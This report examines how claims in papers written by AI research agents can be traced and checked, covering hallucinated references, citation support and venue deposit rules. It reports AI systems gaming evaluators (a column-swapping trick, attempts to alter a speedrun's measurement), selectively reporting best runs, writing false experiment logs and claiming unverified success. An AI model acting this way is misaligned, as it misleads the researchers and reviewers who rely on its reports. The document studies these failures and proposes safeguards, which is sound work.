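Even looking up a title takes some care, because references to real papers often contain small errors. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, therefore accept near matches. They count *d*, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one title into the other, and calculate

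similarity = 1 − *d* / (length of the longer title)

A similarity of at least 0.9 counts as a match, so a 65-character title can have up to six wrong characters and still match.

### Google's reference check

Meng and colleagues checked whether the references in their 75 papers exist. They searched four databases (Semantic Scholar, arXiv, OpenAlex and Crossref) by identifier and title. A language model then compared each entry with the records, partly to catch entries that attach a real DOI to an invented description. Entries that matched no record counted as hallucinated. People reviewed every flagged entry and cleared the real papers that the search had missed.

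| Agent | Hallucinated references | Share | Where the references came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 0 of 337 | 0% | Database search |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 0 of 159 | 0% | Database search |
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 196 | 1.5% | Database search and a built-in list |
| AI-Researcher | 21 of 222 | 9.5% | The model's memory |
| DeepScientist | 42 of 201 | 20.9% | The model's memory |

A language model that writes a reference from memory produces likely text. *GhostCite* (2026) explains that the model combines authors, venues and technical terms that are common in a field into a plausible entry. One such entry, from DeepScientist, is "Autonomous LLM Agents for Code Generation" by J. Smith and A. Doe. An agent that retrieves its references avoids this problem by copying the title and authors from a database record, but it can still choose an irrelevant paper or describe a paper wrongly.

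Access to a database doesn't guarantee that an agent will search it. DeepScientist was instructed to look up references in three databases, but the logs of all 15 runs show that it never did.

The two perfect results are good evidence for retrieval, but finding no invented references in 159 entries is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

The audit also didn't test support. ScientistOne does check it while it writes, but only against abstracts.

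### A real paper under the wrong title

AutoResearchClaw's three hallucinated references are all the same entry, "SGD with Momentum" by Sutskever and colleagues, from a 2013 conference, which appears in three papers. The cited paper exists, but its title is "On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning". The informal title came from a hand-compiled list of influential papers that shipped with the software, so the language model didn't invent it.

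AutoResearchClaw has a citation check, which Liu and colleagues describe as a series of searches by DOI, title and other identifiers. The check is supposed to remove hallucinated references, but this one still appeared in all three papers on EPLB.

The similarity between the two titles is at most 0.26, so a program that compares titles would report no match. But a reader could still find the paper from the authors, year and conference, so this is an error in the citation's details.

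Some of AI-Researcher's 21 cases are also garbled references to real papers. For example, it cited a 2014 conference paper by Ariel Rabkin and colleagues as "JetStream: Enabling wide-area data streaming", but the paper's title is "Aggregation and Degradation in JetStream". The audit's counts therefore include both invented references and garbled ones. Garbled references are less serious because a reader has a good chance of finding the source.

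### AI literature reviews in physics

Hell, Vovk and colleagues separate the two kinds of error in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (July 2026). They had human experts and AI models search the literature for the same eight research projects. The models were ordinary assistants with web search, mostly from mid-2025, not full research agents. Each could suggest up to 50 papers per project.

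The researchers checked the references that the human expert had not also found:

1. They looked up the DOI. If it worked, they compared the title, first author, year and journal with the official record.
2. If the DOI didn't work, they followed the web link and made the same comparison.
3. If the link didn't work either, they searched for the title. A reference that they still couldn't find counted as invented.

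| Model | References | All details correct | Wrong details | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 196 | 46 | 149 | 1 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 139 | 108 | 31 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 306 | 57 | 228 | 21 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 (one project) | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The three mid-2025 models invented 3% of their references and got details wrong in another 64%, most often the first author. The newer model made no mistakes on the one project the researchers tested it on. They think better search tools and more checking probably explain the improvement, not just a better language model.

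The 3% figure may be too low. If a model invented a paper but gave it the DOI of an unrelated real one, the procedure would stop at the first step and record the citation as having wrong details. In 54 cases, the title, first author, year and journal were all wrong. Some of these may be invented papers and others real papers with the wrong DOI. If all 54 were invented, the rate would be 12%.

The definition of a hallucinated reference affects the count even more. Sakai and colleagues also call a reference hallucinated if at least two key details, such as the title and authors, match no reliable source. Under a similar rule, about half of the mid-2025 models' references would count as hallucinated.

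A correct reference can still be irrelevant to the project. The experts judged 13% of Deep Research's suggestions irrelevant, compared with 38% of ChatGPT-4o's and 48% of Gemini's.

### Measuring support: precision and recall

Researchers usually measure support with two numbers. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation that have full support from the sources they cite. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant to their sentence. The following example is invented:

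| Sentence | Cited source | What the source contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ecologists count birds from sound recordings. | A | A describes this practice. |
| 2. The best program identifies 84% of recordings correctly. | B, C | B reports 84%. C is about whales. |
| 3. Wind noise lowers its accuracy by half. | D | D reports that wind lowers accuracy by a tenth. |
| 4. Most forest recordings contain wind noise. | None | |
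| 5. We therefore focus on wind noise. | None | |

Sentence 5 only announces a plan, so it needs no citation. The other four need one, but only sentences 1 and 2 are fully supported, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Sentence 4 may well be true, but it counts against recall because a reader has no source to check.

Precision depends on how strict the judge is. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training agents that write research reports, tells its LLM judge to accept a citation if the source supports some key points of the sentence. Source D would pass because it confirms that wind lowers accuracy, so precision would be 3/4, or 75%. A judge that required the number to be right would reject D, and precision would fall to 50%.

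An agent can improve one number while making the other worse. If it kept only the citation to A, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would fall to 25%.

### How often do the sources support the text?

The best evidence comes from tests of deep research agents, which search the web and write reports but run no experiments. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in this role. A program extracted each cited claim and fetched the cited page. LLM judges then assessed whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim.

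For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of citations led to a relevant page. But only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of claims passed the factual check. A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing the models to search more, GPT-5.4's score on the factual check fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources.

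The scoring may exaggerate the problem. Even a true claim failed if the judge was uncertain or the page didn't mention it. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the agent may not have meant it to cover.

Other tests give different rates. *DeepResearch Bench*, a 2025 set of 100 expert-level research tasks, also checks whether the cited page supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the share of citations that passed this check ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a benchmark based on user requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The models, tasks and scoring rules differ too much for these numbers to show a trend.

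*Who is the Agent to Blame?* traced errors to individual components. Components that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in about 1–15% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a component that summarized all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of sentences.

Many of these systems' errors are missing or incomplete citations rather than false statements. About 31% of the errors by AI-Q's coordinating agent were statements that its material didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. The researchers raised citation recall by 5% by telling this agent not to use uncited information and giving it original excerpts instead of another agent's notes.

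People also find it hard to judge whether a source supports a claim. On 50 test sentences, the study's automatic method chose the same label as the human annotators 76% of the time, but the annotators sometimes disagreed with each other and needed a third person to decide.

### Hallucinated references in papers that people sign

Hallucinated references also appear in papers by human authors, many of whom now use AI to search and write. Counts of these references show how often authors and reviewers miss them, but they don't measure how autonomous agents perform.

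Sakai and colleagues checked papers from three leading conferences on language processing. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyzes 100 hallucinated references that the company GPTZero found in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025.

| Conference papers | Checked | With at least one hallucinated reference |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2024 | 7,236 | 20 (0.3%) |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2025 | 10,606 | 275 (2.6%) |
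| NeurIPS 2025 | 4,841 | 53 (1.1%) |

The highest rate in the language-processing group was 3.7%, at EMNLP 2025. GPTZero, which sells a citation-checking tool, also found more than 50 hallucinated references in submissions to ICLR 2026, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found hallucinated references in 2.3% of papers at a 2026 conference on computing education.

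People who sign a paper are responsible for its references, even if an AI tool supplied them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that Kyunghyun Cho, a prominent AI researcher at New York University, publicly apologized for AI-generated references in a NeurIPS paper he coauthored.

Automatic checks still need human review. Sakai and colleagues' program flagged 2,950 papers, but people confirmed a hallucinated reference in only 295. Many false alarms came from errors in reading the PDFs. The flags were more reliable when a paper had several suspicious references. Of the 77 papers with four or more, 59 contained a hallucinated reference.

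Some bad references don't come from AI. Authors cited nonexistent works before language models existed, and they can copy faulty entries from Google Scholar or a reference manager. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how far the rate of untraceable references had risen above its level before language models came into wide use. They examined 111 million references in four large collections of papers and estimated that these collections gained about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025. By August of that year, the estimated share of hallucinated references ranged from 0.2% on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, to 1.9% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law.

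These rates are far below the 9.5% and 20.9% for the two agents that wrote references from memory. The methods differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. The two agents that relied only on database searches did at least as well as the human authors in these collections.

Peer review removes few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

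Estimates of how many papers are affected depend heavily on the method. A Columbia University team found hallucinated references in one in 435 science and engineering papers from early 2026, up from one in 1,600 in 2023, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026). The rate for computer science over the whole period was about 0.1%, far below the 3.7% at EMNLP. One likely reason is that the team checked only references with a DOI, which many invented references lack.

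Database lookups may also become less reliable as invented works enter the databases. La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* reports that researchers from the University of Warsaw and Samsung found 1,655 records of academic works by apparently fictitious authors. The records had reached DataCite, which registers DOIs, so a lookup could make an invented work appear real.

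## Can a claim be fully traceable and still mislead?

A fully traceable claim can still mislead. An evidence chain shows where a result came from, but the program may have earned a real score without doing the intended task, or the agent may have reported only the best of many scores. A paper can also draw conclusions that its evidence doesn't support. And the chain is no more reliable than the record it leads to, which the agent may have written itself.

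### A real score for the wrong task

LLM-SQL is the table-rearranging task in Google's audit. A language model reading the table can reuse its earlier computation for each row only up to the first difference from what it has already read, so a good solution puts repetitive values first.

Meng and colleagues found that one of ScientistOne's programs gained extra reuse by moving values into the wrong columns. The trick works like this:

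1. The program splits the rows into groups.
2. Within each group, it puts the columns in whatever order creates the most repetition.
3. It puts the original headings back in their original order, above the reordered values.
4. It stacks the groups into one table.

The software normally lines up columns by heading when it stacks tables, which would undo the reordering. The wrong headings from step 3 prevent this. In this invented example, the program swaps the values in rows 3 and 4:

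| Row | City, before | Status, before | City, after | Status, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oslo | open | Oslo | open |
| 2 | Oslo | closed | Oslo | closed |
| 3 | Bergen | open | open | Bergen |
| 4 | Lima | open | open | Lima |

Row 4 now begins with the same word as row 3, which raises the score, but the table lists "open" as a city. The evaluator checked that the number of rows and the total number of characters hadn't changed, but not that each value was still under its own heading.

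Rerunning the code cannot expose the trick, because it uses the same evaluator with the same gap. A reader could trace the score from the paper to the log, the evaluator and the program without finding a discrepancy. Comparing the paper with the code might not help either, since a paper could accurately report that the program orders the columns separately for each group.

Someone who reads the code can notice the problem, but only one of the audit's five LLM judges flagged it in ScientistOne's program. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher had independently found the same trick. Two judges flagged DeepScientist's program, and only AI-Researcher's received the three votes needed to count as a violation. The audit therefore reported zero violations for ScientistOne and DeepScientist, although each had at least one.

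A majority vote works poorly for catching tricks that most judges overlook. If each of five judges has a 30% chance of noticing a trick, at least three will notice it only 16% of the time, but at least one will notice it 83% of the time. (This assumes the judges are independent, and five runs of the same model may miss the same tricks.) If a single vote had been enough to trigger human review, reviewers would have had only five more papers to check from ScientistOne, DeepScientist and AutoResearchClaw, including the two missed cases.

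More attempts at a task also seem to produce more solutions that game the score. When ScientistOne could submit up to four versions of a program in each step of its search, almost none of its LLM-SQL solutions gamed the score. The share rose to about 50% with eight versions and about 70% with 20. These figures are rough because they come from single runs, but the pattern makes sense because a search that keeps the highest-scoring programs will also keep any trick that raises their scores.

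Other agents have tried to tamper with the measurement. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which three models had to speed up the training of a small image classifier. All three tried to change what the test software measured. Fable was the most persistent, although it also found a new record solution.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions by AI research agents and found that only three (1.2%) were novel. Agents that departed from standard techniques were more likely to exploit a loophole than to produce a valid new approach, so an unusual solution with a high score deserves a closer look.

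### The best of 20 equal runs

A correct number can also mislead when the agent leaves out the other numbers. This happened in InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new way of training language models. The goal was to match the gains from a recent method developed by humans that neither model had seen.

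Neither agent came close to matching the human method. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% in a stricter comparison at similar training times. Fable's method didn't help at all. Both agents had also repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good score by luck. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). In its write-up, Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol left its reruns out entirely.

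Reporting only the best of 20 runs can make a method with no effect look like an improvement. Suppose the standard method averages 60%, and scores from individual runs are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The agent's new method has no effect, so its scores follow the same distribution. A single run has about a 96.6% chance of scoring below 61.82%, but the chance that all 20 do is only 0.966²⁰, or about half. On average, the best of the 20 scores 61.9%.

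| Runs of the useless method | Average lead of the best run | Chance that the best run beats one run of the standard method | Chance that at least one run passes a 5% significance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.8 points | 75% | 14% |
| 20 | 1.9 points | 95% | 64% |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 99% | 99% |

The third column doesn't depend on the bell curve. If 21 runs are equally good, each is equally likely to come out best, so the method with 20 runs has the best one 20 times out of 21.

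Choosing the best run separately for each dataset makes the inflation worse. According to *Beyond fabrication*, the InnovationEval agents submitted the best result per dataset. If luck affected each of four datasets independently, picking the run with the best average would give a lead of about 0.9 points, while picking the best run for each dataset would give 1.9.

An evidence chain for the winning score would lead to a real run, but not to the other 19 runs, because they support no claim in the paper. Retesting the saved model wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it would get the same score on the same test. The saved model may even be slightly better than the others, but the paper's claim is about the method. Testing that claim would require training new models with fresh random seeds, and these would average 60% again.

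The agent already has the data to show that its method is useless. The average of all 20 runs would fall within about 0.4 points of 60% in 95 cases out of 100. Repeating an experiment is good practice if the paper reports every run.

The InnovationEval write-ups also barely acknowledged existing methods, even when the agents' reasoning showed that they had built on them. In a later run, GPT-6 Astra based its solution on a partial copy of the human method, which it had probably seen in training. It searched the starting code for the method's name but never mentioned the method as a source. Checking that every citation is real and relevant would not reveal a missing citation.

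### When the conclusion goes beyond the evidence

Kosmos, an agent from Edison Scientific, links every statement in its reports to a published paper or to analysis code. In *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), experts checked 102 statements from three reports without seeing the linked papers or code. They looked for support in the literature or did their own analysis, and judged 79.4% of the statements accurate.

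| Type of statement | Accurate | Number implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature review | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

Every statement Kosmos made had a source, yet about one in five was wrong. The evaluators checked only 19 interpretations, so the true accuracy for interpretations could be from about 35% to 80%, but it is probably lower than for the other two types of statement. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. The evaluators also found that some of its claims were too strong.

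One discovery that Mitchener and colleagues highlight shows how a sound analysis can lead to an overconfident conclusion. Researchers had cooled mice by activating certain brain cells, and Kosmos analyzed data on chemicals from their brains. Its estimates for the 15 most affected chemicals were almost identical to those in the human analysis. Kosmos and the human analysts both concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA.

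Kosmos also concluded that the brains weren't making more nucleotides from scratch, because it found no strong correlation between the nucleotides and their raw materials. But the data included only the amount of each chemical, not how fast the brain was making it. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data were not enough to answer this question.

An agent with incomplete evidence can also avoid misleading readers by claiming only what that evidence supports. In one project by XCIENTIST, the agent with validation contracts, the records included test files for the parts of a new method but not comparable results for every part. Wang and colleagues report that the agent limited its conclusion to the whole system's performance and efficiency and did not say how much each part contributed.

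Kosmos dates from 2025, and newer agents probably interpret results better. But in *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines* (2026), experts reviewed 60 generated claims about brain scans and judged that most still needed minor or major revision. LLM reviewers rated the claims' wording as clearer than the experts did.

New claims are especially hard to check against the literature. *CONFIRM* (2026), another study of AI-generated claims about brain scans, was able to determine whether the literature supported the claim in 96 cases. In another 221, it found no direct evidence on the exact comparison. Such claims may be the most interesting, but a reader has to judge them from the agent's own evidence. Machine-checked proofs avoid this problem because the computer checks the conclusion itself.

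### Can readers trust the record?

Apart from the main score, most numbers in ScientistOne's papers trace only to an experimental log that its programming agent keeps. The 98.1% match rate therefore shows only that the papers agree with the log. If the agent copied a result into the log incorrectly, the paper could repeat the error and still pass the check.

Agents sometimes write false records. For example, while its first configuration was still running, GLM-5.3 wrote that it had run four. Records can also be incomplete, because an agent may not save every value it calculates.

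An append-only log addresses part of the problem. Software outside the agent's control records each event with the time, and nobody can later edit or delete an entry. One way to make changes detectable is to use a hash, a short fingerprint of a text that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the hash of entry n. If someone changes entry 7, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An outsider who has kept only the latest hash can detect the change. With such a log, an agent could not hide 19 of its 20 training runs. But the log can't prevent false entries, and it doesn't cover experiments run on a computer that isn't connected to it.

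An outside evaluator, which the agent can use but not change, stops the agent from inventing a score or altering the test. The agent can still exploit a gap in the test, and ScientistOne's column trick worked on this kind of evaluator. The evaluator should also record every submission, because otherwise an agent could submit 20 versions and report only the best one.

Researchers can also register a plan or prediction before they see the results. In *HERA* (2026), an evaluation of an agent that measures quantum devices, the researchers wrote down two predictions and stored a hash of them before a second expert graded the agent's claims. One prediction was that the two experts would agree exactly on at least 70% of the items. They agreed on 64.8%, and the researchers reported that the prediction had failed.

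Anyone with the original text can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. But a hash doesn't show when it was made, so someone else has to record when it arrived. A dishonest researcher could also seal 20 different predictions and reveal only the one that came true, which is selective reporting again. A public registry that lists every sealed prediction would prevent this. Registration can't make a vague plan precise, though, and changing an agent's plan is sometimes justified.

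### Is it enough to make checking cheap?

A reasonable reply to all these cases is that traceability was only meant to make claims easy to check, not to prove them true. The checker in *Beyond fabrication* "certifies provenance, not correctness", and Meng and colleagues write that their audit doesn't cover scientific correctness or novelty.

Checking is becoming cheaper. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well AI systems find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. One system found 99% of the errors in July 2026, up from about 30% for the best systems a year and a half earlier. The lowest price for finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. However, the 99% comes from papers with a single error each, and all the errors were of types that the researchers had defined in advance.

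Checking a long report can still take an expert a lot of time. A typical Kosmos report contains three or four discoveries, each with about 25 claims. At the average accuracy in the experts' test, about five claims per discovery would be wrong. Each discovery draws on eight or nine runs by Kosmos's subagents. Mitchener and colleagues assume that a data analysis takes an expert two hours, so repeating these runs would take 16 to 18 hours if they were all data analyses. Reading the existing code should be faster, but they say finding the valuable discoveries still takes a lot of expert time.

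Links may also make readers less careful. *Beyond fabrication* cites earlier research showing that people rely too much on automated systems that seem competent. A reader who sees a link after every sentence may assume that someone has checked it. Traceability makes checking easier, but it doesn't protect readers unless someone checks.

A full record helps more with some errors than with others. If it contains every run and the agent couldn't edit it, selective reporting is the easiest problem to catch, because a program can count the runs and compare their average with the reported score. The column trick is also visible in the code, but four of five judges read that code without flagging it. Once someone knows about the trick, a short program can check that every value is still under its own heading, though the next trick will probably need a different check.

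Readers can't tell from the record alone whether it is complete. They need to check it against an independent source, such as the computing provider's list of jobs. If the provider billed for 20 training runs and the record contains only one, the record is incomplete.

Overreaching conclusions are the hardest errors to settle, because two people can have all the evidence and still disagree about what follows from it. In *HERA*, the two experts gave the same grade on 78% of the items about the agent's decisions, but on only 57% of those about its inferences.

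## Who could require traceability, and what would they have to require?

Developers, preprint servers, conferences, journals, funders and employers could require evidence along with an agent's paper, but few of them do. Most rules in force in late 2026 either require authors to disclose their use of AI or penalize them for mistakes visible in the text. To make claims traceable, these bodies would also have to require the code, the raw results and a record of every run.

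### Developers can stop a paper first

Developers control the software that releases the paper. ScientistOne, for example, abandons a run if too few claims have support. Such built-in checks can be more reliable than written instructions. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent with only written instructions reported success on all eight of its tasks, but none of the results passed verification. The agent's reports matched the verified results only after the researchers built checks into the software.

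But the developer also decides how strict the check is. FARS, the agent that wrote 166 papers in public, checks the quality of its research proposals, but after repeated failures it lets the best available draft through. Tang and colleagues explain that the agent could otherwise go on revising forever. That is sensible for a system that has to keep running, but reaching the next stage doesn't prove that a proposal was good enough.

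Voluntary openness can also decline. Ding and colleagues cite an index of how much AI developers disclose about their models, in which average transparency has fallen as commercial stakes have risen.

### arXiv punishes what shows in the text

arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, clarified its penalties in May 2026. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output, as FlowingData (2026) reports. Everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of it, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

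After the ban, arXiv will post an author's papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them. According to Analytics Insight, a moderator has to flag the problem, a section chair has to confirm it, and authors can appeal.

The evidence that counts is visible in the paper itself. Examples in CERN Courier (2026) include references to nonexistent papers and comments the model left behind, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Aaron Tay, a data librarian in Singapore, points out that tools that retrieve real papers almost never invent references, though they may still misrepresent those papers.

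An agent can therefore follow arXiv's rule and still misreport its work. AI Scientist-v2 had no hallucinated references in Google's audit, but the auditors reproduced only 5 of its 12 main scores. Research-integrity experts also doubt that arXiv can enforce the rule at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

### Conferences mostly ask who did the work

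For its 2026 conference, ICLR searched for hallucinated references with a program that looked up references in databases and on the web. ICLR (2026) reports many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people looked at each paper with a flagged reference. The organizers desk-rejected (rejected without a full review) every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference, but authors could appeal. Undisclosed extensive AI use also led to desk rejection, according to ICLR (2025).

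ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper for the 2027 conference to include a section on AI use. Authors must say whether AI proposed hypotheses, helped design experiments, implemented methods or interpreted results. The policy recommends but does not require disclosure of AI use for drafting text, finding literature and formatting references. A substantial falsehood from a language model counts as an ethics violation by the authors and may lead to desk rejection.

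A reviewer can learn from this section who did the work, but not whether the evidence supports the results. The ICLR guidelines encourage authors to submit code but don't require it, and reviewers don't have to look at it, so an agent's paper can go through the whole review process without anyone opening a log.

Requiring logs would also make it harder to keep submissions anonymous. ICLR desk-rejects submissions if any file reveals who the authors are, and raw logs often contain user names and folder paths. Authors would need a tool to remove these, or the conference could collect the logs after acceptance.

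NeurIPS has relied largely on authors' own statements. In 2025, it welcomed the use of any suitable tool and asked authors to describe AI use that was an important part of their method. According to *NeurIPS LLM policy on authorship and disclosure* (2026), only humans can be authors, and the conference can revoke a paper's publication status for violations. In NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist* for 2026, authors themselves report whether their main claims match the results.

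Venues also disagree about what a false reference means. After GPTZero found hallucinated references in 53 NeurIPS papers, the conference replied that such references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, because an author may have used AI only to format a citation. Critics were unimpressed by the reply, which *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes in full. Dietterich disagrees with the conference, saying that unchecked output means "we can't trust anything in the paper". A false reference is weak evidence about the experiments, but it shows that nobody checked that part of the paper. With the logs, reviewers could check the experiments directly.

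NeurIPS has a much stricter rule for its 2026 position paper track, which publishes arguments for a point of view. NeurIPS says that people must do substantially all the writing and that authors must state how they used AI. The organizers ran the submissions through a commercial AI-text detector, and NeurIPS announced that it would desk-reject 178 papers (18.4%) and ask the authors of another 123 (12.7%) for evidence of human work. Because this rule is about who wrote the text, a human-written paper with invented numbers would not break it, even though an AI-written paper with perfect records would.

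ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, can discipline reviewers under its *LLM Policy* for hallucinated content in their reviews, but reviewers don't necessarily have to read appendices or supplementary files. ICML also tries to stop authors from submitting many small variations on one theme by treating all of an author's submissions as prior work. This could limit how many agent-produced papers someone submits, but it doesn't make each paper easier to check.

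### Journals, funders and employers

The American Economic Association's journals already require authors to deposit data and code, and a data editor checks before publication whether the results can be reproduced. A similar rule for agents' papers would catch many scores that don't reproduce, but not selective reporting. Many journals also follow the Committee on Publication Ethics' 2023 position that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work.

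Funders and employers often pay for the computing, so they could compare an agent's log with the bill. A funder could require the full log as a condition of a grant. An employer could treat the log like a laboratory notebook, which belongs to the institution and may not be altered afterward.

Funders could also pay for the checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that agents make ideas easy to generate while testing them remains slow and costly, and urges funders to invest in experimental facilities and in access to agents. Google DeepMind builds such agents, so it has an interest in funders paying for access, but independent researchers need that access to test the agents.

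### What developers release now

The survey by Ding and colleagues offers a ready-made list of requirements. It proposes eight disclosures, each with the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept, and counts how many of 24 existing systems already make five of them:

| Disclosure | Minimum evidence | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | A list of the points where people stepped in | 21 |
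| Code | A repository that runs | 20 |
| Selection of results | The number of attempts and the rule for choosing | 16 |
| Seeds or execution traces | Files that let others repeat the run | 9 |
| Novelty check | The method, plus a check on a sample | 9 |
| Baseline | Its source and how much tuning it got | Not counted |
| Independent review | A reviewer other than the system that made the claim | Not counted |
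| Hypotheses | A dated record made in advance | Not counted |

The counts for selection and novelty are rough. A second person classified ten of the systems from their abstracts and agreed with the first on those two items only 60% of the time, compared with 90% for released files.

Ding and colleagues want reviewers to apply the list strictly. A link to a repository counts only if the repository includes the scripts, data and software environment. A trace must contain the seed, prompts, tool calls, model and outputs, so a selected transcript isn't enough. But the list doesn't require papers to link individual claims to evidence, so a paper could satisfy all eight items and still leave the reader to search thousands of log lines for one number.

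### How FARS archives its papers

FARS shows that software can save most of these records automatically. When an experiment finishes, the system immediately commits its output to version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. It published its plans, drafts, code, logs and papers on GitLab, a code-sharing site.

The developers submitted only three of the 166 papers to arXiv, each with a statement that AI had generated it. Before submission, people checked the papers' facts, citations and consistency with the files behind them, but left the ideas, experiments and results unchanged. One volunteer reviewer had raised integrity concerns about the files behind one of the three papers, and Tang and colleagues do not say how they resolved these concerns.

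The archive has other weaknesses as evidence. FARS runs the GitLab account itself, so outsiders have to trust the system's record. The agent also writes from a "blueprint" that links each central claim to its experiments and files, but Tang and colleagues don't list the blueprint among the published files. Without it, readers have to find the evidence for each claim themselves.

### A minimal package, and one paper's way through it

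A minimal deposit would include these links and a record that the agent cannot edit:

- the paper, with a link from each claim to its evidence;
- the code, in the exact version that produced the results;
- the raw results of each run, before any averaging;
- a log of all runs, including failures, with the computing bill for comparison;
- the environment: software versions, settings, seeds, data and trained models.

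The last item is easy to neglect, and missing data or trained models were what most often prevented an audit in the ReAgent test.

Suppose an agent's paper says that a new method cuts the error in forecasting electricity demand from 5.2% to 4.8%. The example is invented, but a conference could handle it like this:

1. A program checks that the package is complete and looks up the references. One reference has no match, so a person investigates and finds that the authors had translated its title.
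2. The program compares the log with the computing bill. The bill lists 46 jobs and the log only 40. The authors show that the other six crashed at startup, and add them to the log.
3. The program traces the main numbers. The 5.2% is the old method's average over five runs, but the 4.8% is the new method's best run. All five of its runs gave 4.8%, 5.0%, 5.1%, 5.2% and 5.4%, which average 5.1%.
4. The conference runs each method again with a new seed, and repeats two other runs that it picks at random. The results are consistent with the log.
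5. A human reviewer concludes that a lead of 0.1 points is too small to matter when single runs differ by up to 0.6. All the data also come from one country, so the claim that the method works for "power grids" is too broad. The reviewer recommends that the authors rewrite the paper as a negative result.

A conventional reviewer would probably have missed the main problem, because 4.8% is a real result and the paper doesn't mention the other four runs. Since automatic checks make mistakes, a person should review each flag before anyone imposes a penalty.

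### What would it cost?

Machine grading is fairly quick. Into the Unknown used an LLM judge that took about 63 hours to grade 135 papers, or 28 minutes each. Lee and colleagues report that the agents took 1,943 hours to produce those papers, so grading added about 3%. At the same pace, grading the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 would take about 10,000 hours, or roughly four days with 100 judges running in parallel.

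These figures leave out the work of preparing a separate grading list for each task and having scientists review it. Half an hour is also too short to repeat most of the experiments.

Human time is probably the tighter limit. If a judge wrongly flagged one NeurIPS submission in ten, people would have to check more than 2,000 false alarms. The FARS developers selected 88 volunteers, but 33 never submitted a review.

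### Objections to a deposit rule

Small groups may lack the staff to prepare such a package. For an agent's paper, most of the files already exist and software can collect them, but people who run experiments by hand would have more work to do. Conferences already have rules that burden newcomers. ICLR 2027, for example, allows each author only one submission without a coauthor qualified to review, partly because about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no such coauthor, according to ICLR. Venues could make a deposit rule easier on small groups by supplying the software and paying for the reruns.

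Some data, such as patient records, must stay confidential. Google DeepMind points to OpenSAFELY, a system that gives researchers secure access to health data, as a possible model for agents. An auditor could similarly send the code to the data and receive only the results. Companies may also want to protect trade secrets. A venue could let them withhold files, as long as they state in the paper which claims nobody outside the company can check.

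Many experiments cost too much to repeat. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time, which would cost $9,000 at $3 an hour. A partial rerun is cheaper and can still deter false entries if the venue picks the runs after the authors have deposited the log. Suppose 4 of 40 logged results are false and the venue repeats five at random. The chance that it misses all four is

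(36/40) × (35/39) × (34/38) × (33/37) × (32/36) ≈ 0.57

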